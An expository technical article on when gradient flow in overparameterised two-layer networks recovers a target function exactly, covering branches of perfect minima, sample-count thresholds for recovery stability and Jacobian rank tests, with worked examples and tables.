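# Gradient flow near zero training error: when an overparameterised network generalises, and which initialisations and samples make that stable

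## The network, the training flow and what counts as generalising

An artificial neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function reproduce a set of examples. Each example, or sample, pairs an input with a label, and a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than samples. Such a network can usually reach exactly zero loss in infinitely many ways, because the samples impose fewer conditions than there are parameters. Some of these zero-loss settings give correct outputs on new inputs but most do not, so whether the trained network generalises depends on which one the training reaches.

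Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent, the method used in practice to train networks. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, each in the direction in which the loss falls fastest from the current point. As the steps shrink towards zero, the path becomes a smooth curve that obeys a differential equation, and some results are easier to prove for this curve than for the steps. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes in detail how the curve behaves close to zero loss for networks with one hidden layer.

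### Why fitting the data settles so little

The modern form of the question goes back to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that zero training error alone is not evidence of a good function. They trained standard image classifiers after replacing the label of every training image with a random one. One network, with about 1.65 million parameters, was trained on CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, and with data augmentation and weight decay switched off, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. With random labels it still reached 100% in training, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a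 two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points with d coordinates.

Researchers still disagree about how puzzling it is that overparameterised networks generalise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, shows the same behaviour, and that bounds known for decades cover it. Under these bounds, a model with low training error that compresses to a small file will probably do well on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, are less satisfied. They argue that the classical guarantees rest on the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas the length of one model's description depends on the choice of code. Either way, a bound of Wilson's kind applies to an already trained network and doesn't explain why training reached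 that network rather than one that fits the training data equally well but generalises badly.

If the labels come from a function that the network can represent exactly, when does training recover it exactly from fewer samples than parameters? This narrower question has more precise answers. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, call it the recovery puzzle and give two reasons for starting there. Exact recovery avoids the vagueness of "generalise well", and in older fields such as linear regression and compressed sensing, finding the conditions for recovery was the first step towards understanding generalisation. For deep networks, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Recovery Guarantee of Deep Neural Networks at Overparameterization*, proved a weaker, linearised form of recovery for targets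 that a narrower network can express.

### The network and its equations of motion

The network takes an input x with d coordinates and feeds it to m hidden units, or neurons. Neuron k forms the weighted sum wₖ·x, applies a fixed function σ, the activation, and multiplies the result by a number aₖ. The output is the sum over neurons:

g(θ, x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together. There are m output weights aₖ and m vectors of input weights wₖ with d entries each, so M = (d + 1)m numbers in all, and m is the width of the network. A target function f* supplies the labels for n samples x₁, …, xₙ. Writing rᵢ = g(θ, xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ) for the error on sample i, the loss is the sum of squared errors:

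R(θ) = r₁² + … + rₙ²

Gradient flow starts at some θ(0) and moves with velocity dθ/dt = −∇R(θ), where ∇R is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss. For the separate weights this means

daₖ/dt = −2 Σᵢ rᵢ σ(wₖ·xᵢ)

dwₖ/dt = −2aₖ Σᵢ rᵢ σ′(wₖ·xᵢ) xᵢ

(Luo and colleagues print these two lines without the minus sign, although their general definition includes it. Without the minus sign, the loss would increase.) Along the flow, the loss changes at the rate −|∇R|², so it can never increase.

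Every term contains an error rᵢ, so the flow is stationary wherever all the errors are zero, even if the network computes the wrong function there. The output weight aₖ multiplies the whole second line, so a neuron's input weights are momentarily fixed whenever its output weight is zero.

The exact theory needs three assumptions. The first is that the target is itself a network of the same kind, f*(x) = ā₁σ(w̄₁·x) + … with m₀ neurons. Here m₀ is at most m, all the weights ā and w̄ are non-zero, and no two neurons share a w̄. The second is that each label equals f*(xᵢ) exactly; noisy labels need separate treatment. The third is that the activation is analytic, meaning it equals a convergent power series near every point. Luo and colleagues also require its series at zero to have a non-zero constant term, infinitely many non-zero coefficients of even order and infinitely many of odd order.

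That last condition holds exactly when neurons with different input weights are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them is zero at every input unless all its coefficients are zero. The exponential function satisfies it. The common activation tanh does not, because tanh(−w·x) = −tanh(w·x), so neurons with weights w and −w cancel when added. Shifting tanh or the logistic sigmoid sideways by almost any positive amount makes it satisfy the condition.

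The most demanding assumption is that the network can represent the target function exactly. Luo and colleagues defend it with the universal approximation theorem, by which a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. But the exact theorems need the network to equal the target, which is a stronger condition than approximating it.

### Counting directions

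Much of what follows depends on counting the directions that lead along a set of solutions and the directions that lead off it. One exponential neuron with one input coordinate, g = a·e^(wx), is enough to illustrate these terms. For a single sample, x = 1 with label 1, the loss is (a·e^w − 1)², which is zero exactly when a = e^(−w).

The solutions of that equation form a curve in the plane of the two parameters. The curve has *dimension* 1, since one number fixes a position on it. Its *codimension* is the number of parameters minus the dimension, 2 − 1 = 1, and counts the independent directions that lead off the curve.

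The *Jacobian* J is a table of the derivatives of the outputs, with one row per sample and one column per parameter. At the point (a, w) = (1, 0) its only row is (1, 1), so a small increase in either parameter raises the output by the same amount. The *rank* of a table is the number of its linearly independent rows, here 1. The *Hessian* is the square table of second derivatives of the loss and describes how the loss curves. Wherever all errors are zero, it equals 2JᵀJ, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J, so it has the same rank as the Jacobian. At (1, 0) all four of its entries are 2.

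The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along its principal directions. They are 4 along (1, 1), where the loss curves upwards, and 0 along (1, −1), the direction of the curve, where the loss is flat to second order. A step from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.1) raises the loss to about 0.047, while an equally long step to (1.1, −0.1) raises it to about 0.00002.

Here the rank equals the codimension, so the loss rises quadratically in every direction that leaves the set of minima. A loss with this property is *Morse–Bott* there. When the rank is less than the codimension, the loss rises more slowly than quadratically in at least one direction off the set. Such a direction is *degenerate*, and it changes how fast the flow converges to the set.

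Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that at a zero-loss setting of an overparameterised network, the Hessian has n positive eigenvalues, where n is the number of data points, and the rest are zero. This holds for typical labels. If the labels come from a narrower network, the number of positive eigenvalues can be less than n at the settings that reproduce the target.

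### Perfect minima, imperfect minima and small test error

Every point on the curve a = e^(−w) fits the one sample, and each gives a different function, e^(w(x−1)). Suppose the label came from the target e^(x−1). Then the point (1/e, 1) is a *perfect minimum*, a zero-loss setting whose function equals the target on every input. All other points on the curve are *imperfect minima*, which also have zero loss but whose functions differ from the target. For example, the point (1, 0) gives the constant function 1, while the target is about 7.39 at x = 3.

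The usual measures of generalisation are less strict than this. Sterkenburg and colleagues set out the standard definitions for classifiers. The true risk is the probability of an error on a fresh case, the empirical error is the share of errors on the sample, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two. For a network with numerical outputs, the counterpart of true risk is the average squared distance from the target on new inputs. These measures are matters of degree and depend on which inputs turn up, whereas exact recovery requires g(θ, x) = f*(x) for every x. The image classifier with 85.75% test accuracy generalises by any practical standard, but it has not recovered an exact rule for telling cats from dogs.

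With analytic activations, an imperfect minimum is wrong at almost every input, because two analytic functions that differ anywhere differ almost everywhere. The error may still be negligible, so a bound on it is useful even when exact recovery fails.

### Recovery stability

A perfect minimum is of little use if a slight disturbance leads gradient flow to a different function. Luo and colleagues call a setting θ* *recovery stable* if there is a δ > 0 such that gradient flow from every starting point θ₀ less than δ away from θ* converges to some limit θ∞ with g(θ∞, x) = g(θ*, x) for all inputs x. A set of settings is recovery stable if every point in it is.

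The definition restricts only the function, so the flow may converge to different parameters as long as the outputs agree. It also doesn't involve the target, so a stable solution can still be wrong, and a reader has to check separately that θ* is perfect.

Luo and colleagues show that a perfect minimum is recovery stable exactly when some neighbourhood of it contains no imperfect minima. If imperfect minima lie arbitrarily close, a flow that starts at one of them never moves, because all errors are zero, and the function stays wrong. Conversely, because the loss is analytic, a flow that starts close enough to a zero-loss setting converges to a zero-loss setting nearby. If all of those nearby settings are perfect, the flow must end at the target.

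In the one-neuron case, the perfect point (1/e, 1) is not stable, because the curve contains imperfect minima arbitrarily close to it. If we add a second sample from the same target, x = 2 with label e, (1/e, 1) becomes the only solution of the two equations and is therefore stable. But this requires as many samples as parameters, and the theory becomes interesting when fewer samples are enough. A family of perfect minima is called *separated* when almost every point in it has a neighbourhood without imperfect minima.

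All of this is local, meaning that it describes a flow that has already come near a good solution. Zhao and colleagues judge that tracing flows back from there to a typical starting point is still extremely difficult.

### An example with six parameters

The smallest case with real structure has two exponential neurons, two input coordinates and a target made of one neuron:

g(θ, x) = a₁e^(w₁·x) + a₂e^(w₂·x), f*(x) = ā·e^(w̄·x)

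Each neuron has three parameters, so M = 6, with m = 2, m₀ = 1 and d = 2. (Luo and colleagues, who devised the example, introduce the input as one-dimensional, but their six parameters require two coordinates.)

Linear independence makes it easy to list the perfect minima. If w₁ and w₂ differ, one neuron must equal the target and the other must have output weight zero. If they coincide, both must equal w̄, and the output weights must add up to ā. The solutions therefore fall into families, or branches:

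- The **merged branch** consists of the settings (a, w̄, ā − a, w̄) for any number a. It is a straight line, of dimension 1 and codimension 5.
- The **idle-neuron branch** consists of the settings (ā, w̄, 0, w) for any w other than w̄. It is a plane with one point missing, of dimension 2 and codimension 4. Swapping the two neurons gives a mirror image with the same geometry.

The merged line passes through the missing point of each plane, so the perfect minima form one connected set.

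If ā = 2 and w̄ = (1, 0), the target is 2e^(x₁), where x₁ now means the first coordinate of x. On the merged branch, the output weights might be 0.5 and 1.5, or 5 and −3. On the idle-neuron branch, the unused neuron can have any input weights.

Imperfect minima are just as easy to construct. For samples at (0, 0) and (1, 0) with labels 2 and 2e, the parameters a₁ = a₂ = 1, w₁ = (ln 4, 5), w₂ = (ln(2e − 4), −3) fit both exactly. At the new input (0, 1) the target is 2 but the network outputs about 148, because neither sample constrains the second coordinates of w₁ and w₂. Luo and colleagues expect no imperfect minima with six or more samples. Imperfect minima generally exist with fewer, and the branches differ in how many samples are needed to separate them from these minima.

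The choice of initial weights also matters, regardless of their size. If the two neurons start with identical weights, gradient flow changes them at the same rate, so they stay identical. Zhao and colleagues show, for the same network with one input coordinate, that this holds for any data and any analytic loss. In the six-parameter case, the set of identical pairs meets the perfect minima only at the middle of the merged branch, where both output weights are ā/2. A flow that starts from an identical pair therefore cannot reach the idle-neuron branch.

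Zhao, Bai and Zhang (2024), in *Disentangle Sample Size and Initialization Effect on Perfect Generalization for Single-Neuron Target*, experimented with a close relative of this network. They trained two tanh neurons on a one-neuron target, with one input coordinate and an adjustable constant inside each neuron. This network also has six parameters, with each constant acting as the weight on a second input fixed at 1. They measured the distance between the learned function and the target after training, and they call a distance of zero either "recovery" or "perfect generalization".

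To predict the outcome for a particular network, sample and starting point, one has to answer these questions in order:

1. Which parameter settings reproduce the target, and how many samples does each branch of them need before it is separated from the imperfect minima?
2. Are the actual sample points well placed, or only numerous enough?
3. Where does a flow that starts near a branch end, and how fast does it get there?
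4. If it ends at an imperfect minimum, how large is the error on new inputs?
5. Which initial weights, small or large, bring the flow near a separated branch in the first place?
6. How much of the answer survives noisy labels, other activations, more layers and training in finite steps?

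## Counting the samples each family of perfect minima needs

In the six-parameter example, the perfect minima fall into branches because exponential neurons with different input weights are linearly independent. The same reasoning gives a complete list of the perfect minima for networks of any width with any activation that meets the power-series condition (a "generic" activation, as Luo and colleagues call it). The dimension of each branch determines how many samples are needed to separate it from the imperfect minima.

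### Why neurons with distinct input weights are independent

Suppose some combination of r neurons with distinct input weights is zero at every input:

α₁σ(w₁·x) + … + αᵣσ(wᵣ·x) = 0

Luo and colleagues prove that all the coefficients α must be zero by following the neurons along a single straight line. They choose a direction e for which the numbers pₖ = wₖ·e all differ, which is true of almost every direction. At the input x = εe, neuron k has the value σ(pₖε), which depends only on the number ε. If the activation has the power series σ(t) = c₀ + c₁t + c₂t² + …, the terms in εʲ must cancel for each power j separately:

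cⱼ(α₁p₁ʲ + … + αᵣpᵣʲ) = 0

Whenever cⱼ is non-zero, the bracket must be zero. Suppose p₁ is the largest of the pₖ in absolute value. Dividing by p₁ʲ turns the first term in the bracket into α₁. If no other neuron has pₖ = −p₁, the remaining terms shrink towards zero as j grows, so α₁ = 0. If one does, say p₂ = −p₁, its term keeps its size and alternates in sign. Large even j then give α₁ + α₂ = 0 and large odd j give α₁ − α₂ = 0, so both coefficients are zero. The same step then works for the next largest pₖ, and so on. A neuron with pₖ = 0 comes last and contributes αₖc₀, which is zero only if αₖ is.

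The argument uses every part of the power-series condition. For activations that fail it, such as tanh and the logistic sigmoid, Luo and colleagues note that independence still holds if all input weights are non-zero and no two neurons have opposite input weights.

### How the perfect minima fall into branches

Take any perfect minimum and sort its m neurons into groups that share the same input weights. Let r be the number of groups. The neurons in a group all apply the same function to the input, so the network's output depends only on the sum of their output weights. Subtracting the target from the network leaves a combination of neurons with distinct input weights that is zero everywhere. By independence, every coefficient in that combination is zero, which has two consequences:

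- Each input-weight vector w̄ₜ of the target belongs to some group, and the output weights in that group add up to āₜ.
- In every other group, the output weights add up to zero. A surplus neuron on its own is therefore idle, with output weight zero, while surplus neurons that share their input weights cancel one another.

A branch consists of all the perfect minima with the same grouping. Since every target neuron needs a group, r lies between m₀ and m.

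A three-neuron network can match a one-neuron target in four patterns. All three neurons can be copies of the target neuron, or two can be copies while the third is idle. If only one neuron has the target's input weights, the other two either are both idle or cancel each other. Reordering the neurons turns these patterns into ten branches.

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, found the mechanism behind these families. They proved that each critical point of a network, meaning a parameter setting where the gradient of the loss is zero, gives rise to lines of critical points in the network with one more hidden neuron. The merged branch is one such line.

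Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, described the full set for two-layer networks. Each grouping gives one flat subspace. Their formula gives 3 subspaces for the running example, 12 for three neurons and a two-neuron target, and 60 for four neurons and a three-neuron target. They also proved that, for generic activations, no other zero-loss settings exist if the data are unlimited and cover the whole input space. Luo and colleagues extended this analysis to finitely many samples.

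One neuron more than the target needs is enough to connect all the branches. An idle neuron's input weights can move until they match those of an active neuron. Output weight can then shift from the active neuron to its copy until the original is idle and free to move. The loss stays at zero throughout. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) distinguishes global symmetries of the parameters, which hold at every setting, from local ones. Swapping two neurons is a global symmetry. Shifting output weight between two neurons is a local one, because it preserves the function only where their input weights match.

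Trained networks end up on these branches. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks of ten neurons on a four-neuron target, using an activation that meets the condition, and all 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Every one of the 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of a target neuron or part of a surplus group whose output weights added up to zero. Of the surplus neurons, 34 were single neurons with zero output weight and 54 belonged to pairs whose output weights cancelled.

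Copying neurons also creates obstacles to training. A network too narrow to express the target has critical points with non-zero loss, and each of them becomes a set of flat subspaces of critical points in a wider network. Şimşek and colleagues found that these subspaces far outnumber the branches of perfect minima when the network is only slightly wider than a large target needs, but that the branches far outnumber the subspaces when it is much wider. For 100 neurons and a five-neuron target, they show that the ratio of these subspaces to branches is below one in four billion, provided that the narrower networks do not have too many critical points.

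Their training runs are consistent with this explanation. From 50 random starting points on a four-neuron target, networks with five neurons only sometimes reached a global minimum, while networks with 45 neurons did so consistently. But counting subspaces doesn't measure how many starting points lead to each one, so the agreement is suggestive but doesn't prove the cause.

### The dimension of a branch

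The dimension of a branch is the number of parameters that can still vary freely once the grouping is fixed. In a group of k neurons the output weights have a prescribed sum, so k − 1 of them are free. Over all r groups this gives m − r free output weights. The input weights of the m₀ target groups cannot move. Each of the r − m₀ surplus groups can move its shared input-weight vector anywhere, which adds d free numbers per group. The dimension is therefore

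(m − r) + (r − m₀)d

Subtracting this from the total of (d + 1)m parameters gives the codimension:

r + (m + m₀ − r)d

Counting the constraints directly gives the same result. The r groups impose r conditions on sums of output weights. The target or another neuron in the same group determines all but r − m₀ of the m input-weight vectors, and each vector determined this way adds d conditions.

For the running example, the formula gives the codimensions already found, 5 for the merged branch (r = 1) and 4 for the idle-neuron branch (r = 2). Each additional distinct input-weight vector lowers the codimension by d − 1, so the largest branches are those where all m neurons have different input weights, and the smallest are those where every neuron is a copy of a target neuron. When the input has only one coordinate (d = 1), all branches have the same codimension, m + m₀.

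### Why a branch separates when the samples reach its codimension

Every sample adds one equation, g(θ, xᵢ) = f*(xᵢ). The perfect minima satisfy all such equations, so extra samples never remove them. An imperfect minimum gives a function that differs from the target at almost every input, so a new sample excludes it unless the two functions agree there. For almost all choices of samples, each new equation therefore lowers the dimension of the set of imperfect minima by at least one. After n samples, the dimension of this set is at most M − n, where M = (d + 1)m is the number of parameters.

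Once n equals the codimension of a branch, M − n equals the branch's dimension, so the set of imperfect minima has at most the same dimension as the branch. If a set is defined by analytic equations, the points outside it that it approaches arbitrarily closely form a set of lower dimension. For example, a surface without its edge approaches only the edge, which is a curve. The imperfect minima can therefore come arbitrarily close to only a lower-dimensional subset of the branch, and almost every point of the branch has a neighbourhood that contains no imperfect minima.

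Luo and colleagues' result has two qualifications. The first is that separation may require perturbing the samples, though the perturbation can be arbitrarily small. If all the samples in the running example lie on the x₁ axis, they never constrain the second coordinates of the input weights, so adding more samples on that axis doesn't produce separation. Almost any small displacement of the points fixes this.

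Second, separation holds at almost all points of a branch but can fail at some. For example, with the target 2e^(x₁) and four samples at the corners of the unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the number of samples equals the codimension of the idle-neuron branch. These samples separate the branch except where the idle neuron's input weights w have first coordinate 1 or second coordinate 0.

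The point w = (1, ln 2) is one of these exceptions. The setting a₁ = 1.9, w₁ = (1, ln(18/19)), a₂ = 0.1, w₂ = (1, ln 2) is close to it and fits all four samples exactly, but gives about 2.11 instead of 2 at the new input (0, 2). Replacing 0.1 with a smaller number and adjusting the first neuron to match gives imperfect minima arbitrarily close to the perfect one.

The exceptions form two lines in the plane of possible w, so a randomly chosen point on the branch avoids them. By the same dimension count, each sample beyond the threshold lowers the largest possible dimension of the set of exceptions by one.

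Removing all the imperfect minima takes more samples than there are parameters. After M samples in almost any positions, the only imperfect minima that can remain are isolated ones. There are at most countably many of these, and each agrees with the target only on a negligible set of inputs, so almost any further sample excludes them all. In the running example, the proof therefore applies to seven or more samples rather than the expected six, because six equations in six unknowns can still have isolated wrong solutions.

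### The recovery-stability theorem

The dimension count shows when a branch is safe. Showing that a branch is unsafe with fewer samples is harder, because n equations do not always reduce the dimension by n. They always do where the Jacobian has rank n, since the equations are then independent to first order. So the highest rank the Jacobian can reach on a branch matters as well as the codimension.

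This rank depends on how many neurons are idle. The derivative of the output with respect to wₖ contains the factor aₖ, which is zero for an idle neuron, so changing that neuron's input weights has no first-order effect. Luo and colleagues define the *deficient number* l of a branch as the number of surplus input-weight vectors that belong to a single neuron. At a typical point of the branch, this equals the number of idle neurons. Each of the r distinct input-weight vectors contributes one independent function, σ(w·x), through its output weights. All but l of them also contribute d functions, the components of σ′(w·x)x. Copies add no independent functions, because their derivatives are multiples of the same ones. The Jacobian's rank is therefore at most r + (r − l)d.

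For well-placed samples, the theorem of Luo and colleagues has three parts:

- If n ≤ r + (r − l)d, no point of the branch is recovery stable.
- If n ≥ r + (m + m₀ − r)d, almost all points of the branch are recovery stable.
- If n > (d + 1)m, every perfect minimum is recovery stable.

The instability condition in the first part of the theorem must be a strict inequality on branches where the two bounds are equal. As printed, the theorem implies that such a branch is both unstable and stable almost everywhere when n equals the shared bound. For example, the idle-neuron branch has r = 2 and l = 1, so both bounds equal 4 and the condition for instability must be n < 4.

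When the Jacobian has rank n, the zero-loss set near the point is a smooth surface of dimension M − n. If n is below the branch's codimension, this surface has a higher dimension than the branch, so it must contain imperfect minima. If n equals the codimension, the two have the same dimension, so the zero-loss set near that point is the branch itself.

The bounds are equal exactly when each target neuron has at most one copy and each cancelling group has at most two neurons. Each extra copy of a target neuron, and each neuron beyond the second in a cancelling group, widens the gap by d samples. The table applies this to the ten branches of a nine-parameter network with three neurons, two input coordinates and a one-neuron target.

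| Grouping | Number of branches | r | l | Dimension | No point stable up to | Almost all points stable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the target neuron | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 samples | 7 samples |
| Two copies, one idle neuron | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 samples | 6 samples |
| One copy, one cancelling pair | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 samples | 6 samples |
| One copy, two idle neurons | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 samples | 5 samples |

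The theorem is inconclusive between the bounds because first-order information alone cannot determine the answer. For example, u² + v² and u² − v² both have zero first derivatives at the origin, but in the plane the first is zero only at the origin, while the second is zero along two lines.

The merged branch of the running example shows the same behaviour with four samples, the only number for which its stability is undecided. To first order, three of the four equations fix the sum of the output weights and the weighted sum a₁w₁ + a₂w₂. The remaining equation is, to leading order, quadratic in the two coordinates of w₁ − w₂. Its form depends on where the four samples lie. If it resembles u² + v² = 0, almost all of the branch is stable. If it resembles u² − v² = 0, imperfect minima lie arbitrarily close to every point of the branch. Five samples are therefore enough for the merged branch,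 and sometimes four are.

### The optimistic sample size

A weaker form of recovery needs fewer samples still. In their work on local linear recovery, Zhang and colleagues replace the network near a perfect minimum θ* by its linearisation, which consists of all functions of the form

f*(x) + b·∇g(θ*, x)

Here ∇g is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the M parameters, and b is any vector of M numbers. The target has a *local linear recovery guarantee* at θ* if f* is the only function of this form that fits the samples.

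Whether it does depends on the *model rank* at θ*, the number of linearly independent functions among the M derivatives. Zhang and colleagues show that the guarantee holds exactly when the Jacobian on the samples has this rank, which requires at least as many samples as the model rank. When the ranks match, any change b that leaves the outputs on all the samples unchanged leaves the function unchanged everywhere. The *optimistic sample size* of a target is the smallest model rank among all its perfect minima. For analytic networks, if one arrangement of n samples gives the guarantee, almost every arrangement of n samples does.

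As with the Jacobian, the count for two-layer networks is one function for each distinct input-weight vector, plus d more for each vector that belongs to a neuron with non-zero output weight. Every perfect minimum has at least m₀ vectors with such a neuron, so the model rank is at least (d + 1)m₀, with equality when all the neurons are copies of target neurons. Zhang and colleagues prove the formula for tanh networks, where neurons with opposite input weights count as copies. The minimum rank, (d + 1)m₀, is the number of parameters in the narrowest network that can express the target, and it does not depend on the width m of the trained network.

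A linear model has the output θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_Mφ_M(x), where the functions φ are fixed. The derivative with respect to each parameter is the corresponding φ, whatever the values of the parameters. If the φ are linearly independent, the model rank is M at every setting, so every target needs M samples, however simple it is. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the sampling theorem of signal processing, under which reconstructing a periodic signal described by M coefficients takes M evenly spaced measurements. In a neural network, the derivative functions change with the parameters, and fewer of them are independent where neurons coincide or are idle.

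The optimistic sample size also depends on architecture. Zhang and colleagues compare three two-layer networks that can all express the same target, a convolutional network that takes images of 28 by 28 pixels as input. A convolutional network slides a small patch of weights, called a kernel, across the image. With kernels of 3 by 3 pixels, the optimistic sample size for each kernel in the target is 685 if the trained network is also convolutional. It rises to 6,760 if the neurons connect to the same small patches but each has its own weights, and to 530,660 if every neuron connects to every pixel. Unlike extra neurons, extra connections into each neuron raise the optimistic sample size, because more samples are needed to determine that the weights of those connections are zero.

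Local linear recovery is much weaker than recovery stability. In the running example, the optimistic sample size is 3, attained on the merged branch, but no perfect minimum is recovery stable with three samples. The two input-weight vectors can move apart while a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ stays fixed. This changes the function only at second order, so the linearised network's output does not change. With only three samples, the other parameters can cancel the second-order change at all three, so there are imperfect minima arbitrarily close to the perfect ones.

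The optimistic sample size is (d + 1)m₀. Luo and colleagues prove that with more samples than this, in almost any positions, no network of m₀ neurons fits the data except the target and reorderings of its neurons. Wider networks can still fit the data with the wrong function. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that any stronger form of recovery from fewer samples than parameters requires the linear guarantee. In their experiments with very small starting weights, wide networks began to recover the target at a sample size much closer to (d + 1)m₀ than to the parameter count.

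### Two worked cases

The next table gives the thresholds for the running example and for a 1,100-parameter network with 100 neurons, ten input coordinates and a five-neuron target.

| Threshold | Formula | m = 2, m₀ = 1, d = 2 | m = 100, m₀ = 5, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic sample size | (d + 1)m₀ | 3 | 55 |
| Branches with all input weights distinct separate | m + m₀d | 4 | 150 |
| Branches where every neuron copies a target neuron separate | m₀ + md | 5 | 1,005 |
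| No imperfect minima remain | more than (d + 1)m | more than 6 | more than 1,100 |

In the running example, which has six parameters, three samples give only the linear guarantee. With four samples, only two fewer than the number of parameters, almost all of the idle-neuron branch is recovery stable. With five, the same is true of the merged branch.

The saving is much greater in the larger network. With 150 well-placed samples, fewer than one for every seven parameters, gradient flow recovers the target exactly if it starts close enough to almost any point on a branch with five active and 95 idle neurons. The theorem's two bounds coincide on these branches, so 149 samples are too few. The branches on which every neuron copies a target neuron need 1,005 samples for the same guarantee. They are unstable with 55 or fewer, and the theorem does not determine whether they are stable with 56 to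 1,004.

The other branches separate one by one in between. Each additional distinct input-weight vector lowers a branch's threshold by nine samples, so with 500 samples, only the branches with at least 62 distinct vectors have separated.

Adding one idle neuron to the larger network adds 11 parameters but raises the lowest separation threshold by only one sample, whereas adding one more copy of a target neuron raises the threshold of a fully merged branch by ten samples. Neither changes the optimistic sample size, which stays at 55. At any width, the lowest separation threshold exceeds m, so the theorem never guarantees stability with fewer than one sample per d + 1 parameters.

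In practice the target's neuron count, m₀, is usually unknown, so the formulas are more useful for finding which target sizes a given number of samples covers. With 500 samples, 100 neurons and ten input coordinates, the condition m + m₀d ≤ 500 holds for targets of up to 40 neurons. Each of these targets has at least one family of perfect minima that is recovery stable almost everywhere, provided the sample points are well placed. For targets of 41 to 45 neurons the linear guarantee still holds, but 500 samples are too few to reach any family's separation threshold.

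## Testing whether the sample points are well placed

The thresholds above hold for well-placed samples, so a reader with a particular data set still has to check whether its points are well placed. On many branches, computing a rank is enough to decide this. On the others, the answer depends on second-order terms, which give a simple geometric rule in the six-parameter example.

### Separating inputs

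Take r distinct, non-zero input-weight vectors w₁, …, wᵣ and n samples. Luo and colleagues form a matrix with one row for each sample:

σ(w₁·xᵢ), …, σ(wᵣ·xᵢ), σ′(w₁·xᵢ)xᵢ, …, σ′(wᵣ·xᵢ)xᵢ

Each term σ′(w·xᵢ)xᵢ stands for d entries, so the matrix has (d + 1)r columns. The samples are *separating inputs* for these weights if the matrix has full rank, meaning the highest rank its shape allows. If the number of samples is at most the number of columns, full rank means that no row is a linear combination of the others.

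Such samples always exist, and Luo and colleagues find them one at a time. Suppose the rows chosen so far are linearly independent and there are fewer of them than columns. Then some non-zero vector b is orthogonal to all of them. The inner product of b with the row for an input x is a linear combination of the functions σ(w·x) and the components of σ′(w·x)x. These functions are linearly independent, by a power-series argument like the one for the neurons, so the combination is non-zero at some x, and the row for that x is independent of the rows already chosen.

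One good sample is enough to show that almost all samples are good. Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023) explain why in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, using minors, the determinants of square submatrices. A matrix has rank at least k exactly when the sum of the squares of its k × k minors is non-zero. With an analytic activation, this sum is an analytic function of the sample positions, so if it is non-zero for one sample, it is zero only on a closed set of samples of measure zero.

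Samples drawn at random from a continuous distribution are therefore separating with probability one, and they remain separating after any small enough displacement. But regular grids, symmetric designs and repeated measurements are not random draws, so they can lie in the exceptional set.

The argument also needs an activation with enough independent derivatives. For analytic activations other than polynomials, Madden and Thrampoulidis prove that the derivatives with respect to the input weights have rank md or n, whichever is smaller, for almost all weights and inputs. For a polynomial activation, the rank is bounded however many neurons and samples there are. If σ(t) = t³ and the input has two coordinates, all these derivatives are combinations of x₁³, x₁²x₂, x₁x₂² and x₂³, so their rank is at most 4.

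### The rank test

The matrix of separating inputs leaves out the output weights. The Jacobian's entries for an idle neuron's input weights are zero, so its rank can be too low even when the inputs are separating. A test at a particular point on a branch should therefore use the Jacobian.

The computation starts with the derivatives of the network's output at every sample, which form a table of n rows and M columns. The next step is to compute the table's singular values, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks lengths along its principal directions. The number of singular values clearly above rounding error is the table's rank. The last step is to compare this rank with n and with the branch's codimension.

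| Rank of the Jacobian on the sample | Conclusion near that point of the branch |
|---|---|
| Equal to the codimension | No imperfect minima nearby, so the point is recovery stable |
| Equal to n and below the codimension | Imperfect minima arbitrarily close |
| Below both n and the codimension | Undecided |

The first two rows follow from the dimension count behind the recovery-stability theorem. In the top row, any samples beyond the codimension change nothing.

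The bottom row is undecided because the rank can change from point to point. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) gives the general statement for a different parametric model. If the rank is r throughout a neighbourhood of a point, the parameters there that give the same outputs form a smooth surface of dimension K − r, where K is the number of parameters. If the rank equals r only at the point itself, that set may be smaller. The merged branch is an example of the second case, because its Jacobian has rank at most 3 but the rank rises as soon as the two neurons' input weights differ.

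The Jacobian's rank can be low because of the samples or because of the branch, and the two causes need different remedies. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for almost all samples, the rank equals n or the model rank, whichever is smaller. A lower value means the points are badly placed for this setting of the parameters. If the rank has reached the model rank, moving the points cannot raise it. The derivatives do not depend on the labels, so one can estimate the model rank by adding arbitrary unlabelled inputs until the rank stops growing.

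The Jacobian's rank should be compared with the codimension, because the number of parameters can be misleading. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs. It has eight weights, but its Jacobian has rank at most 6. Each neuron's input weights can grow while its output weights shrink to compensate, leaving the function unchanged, and this lowers the maximum rank by one per neuron.

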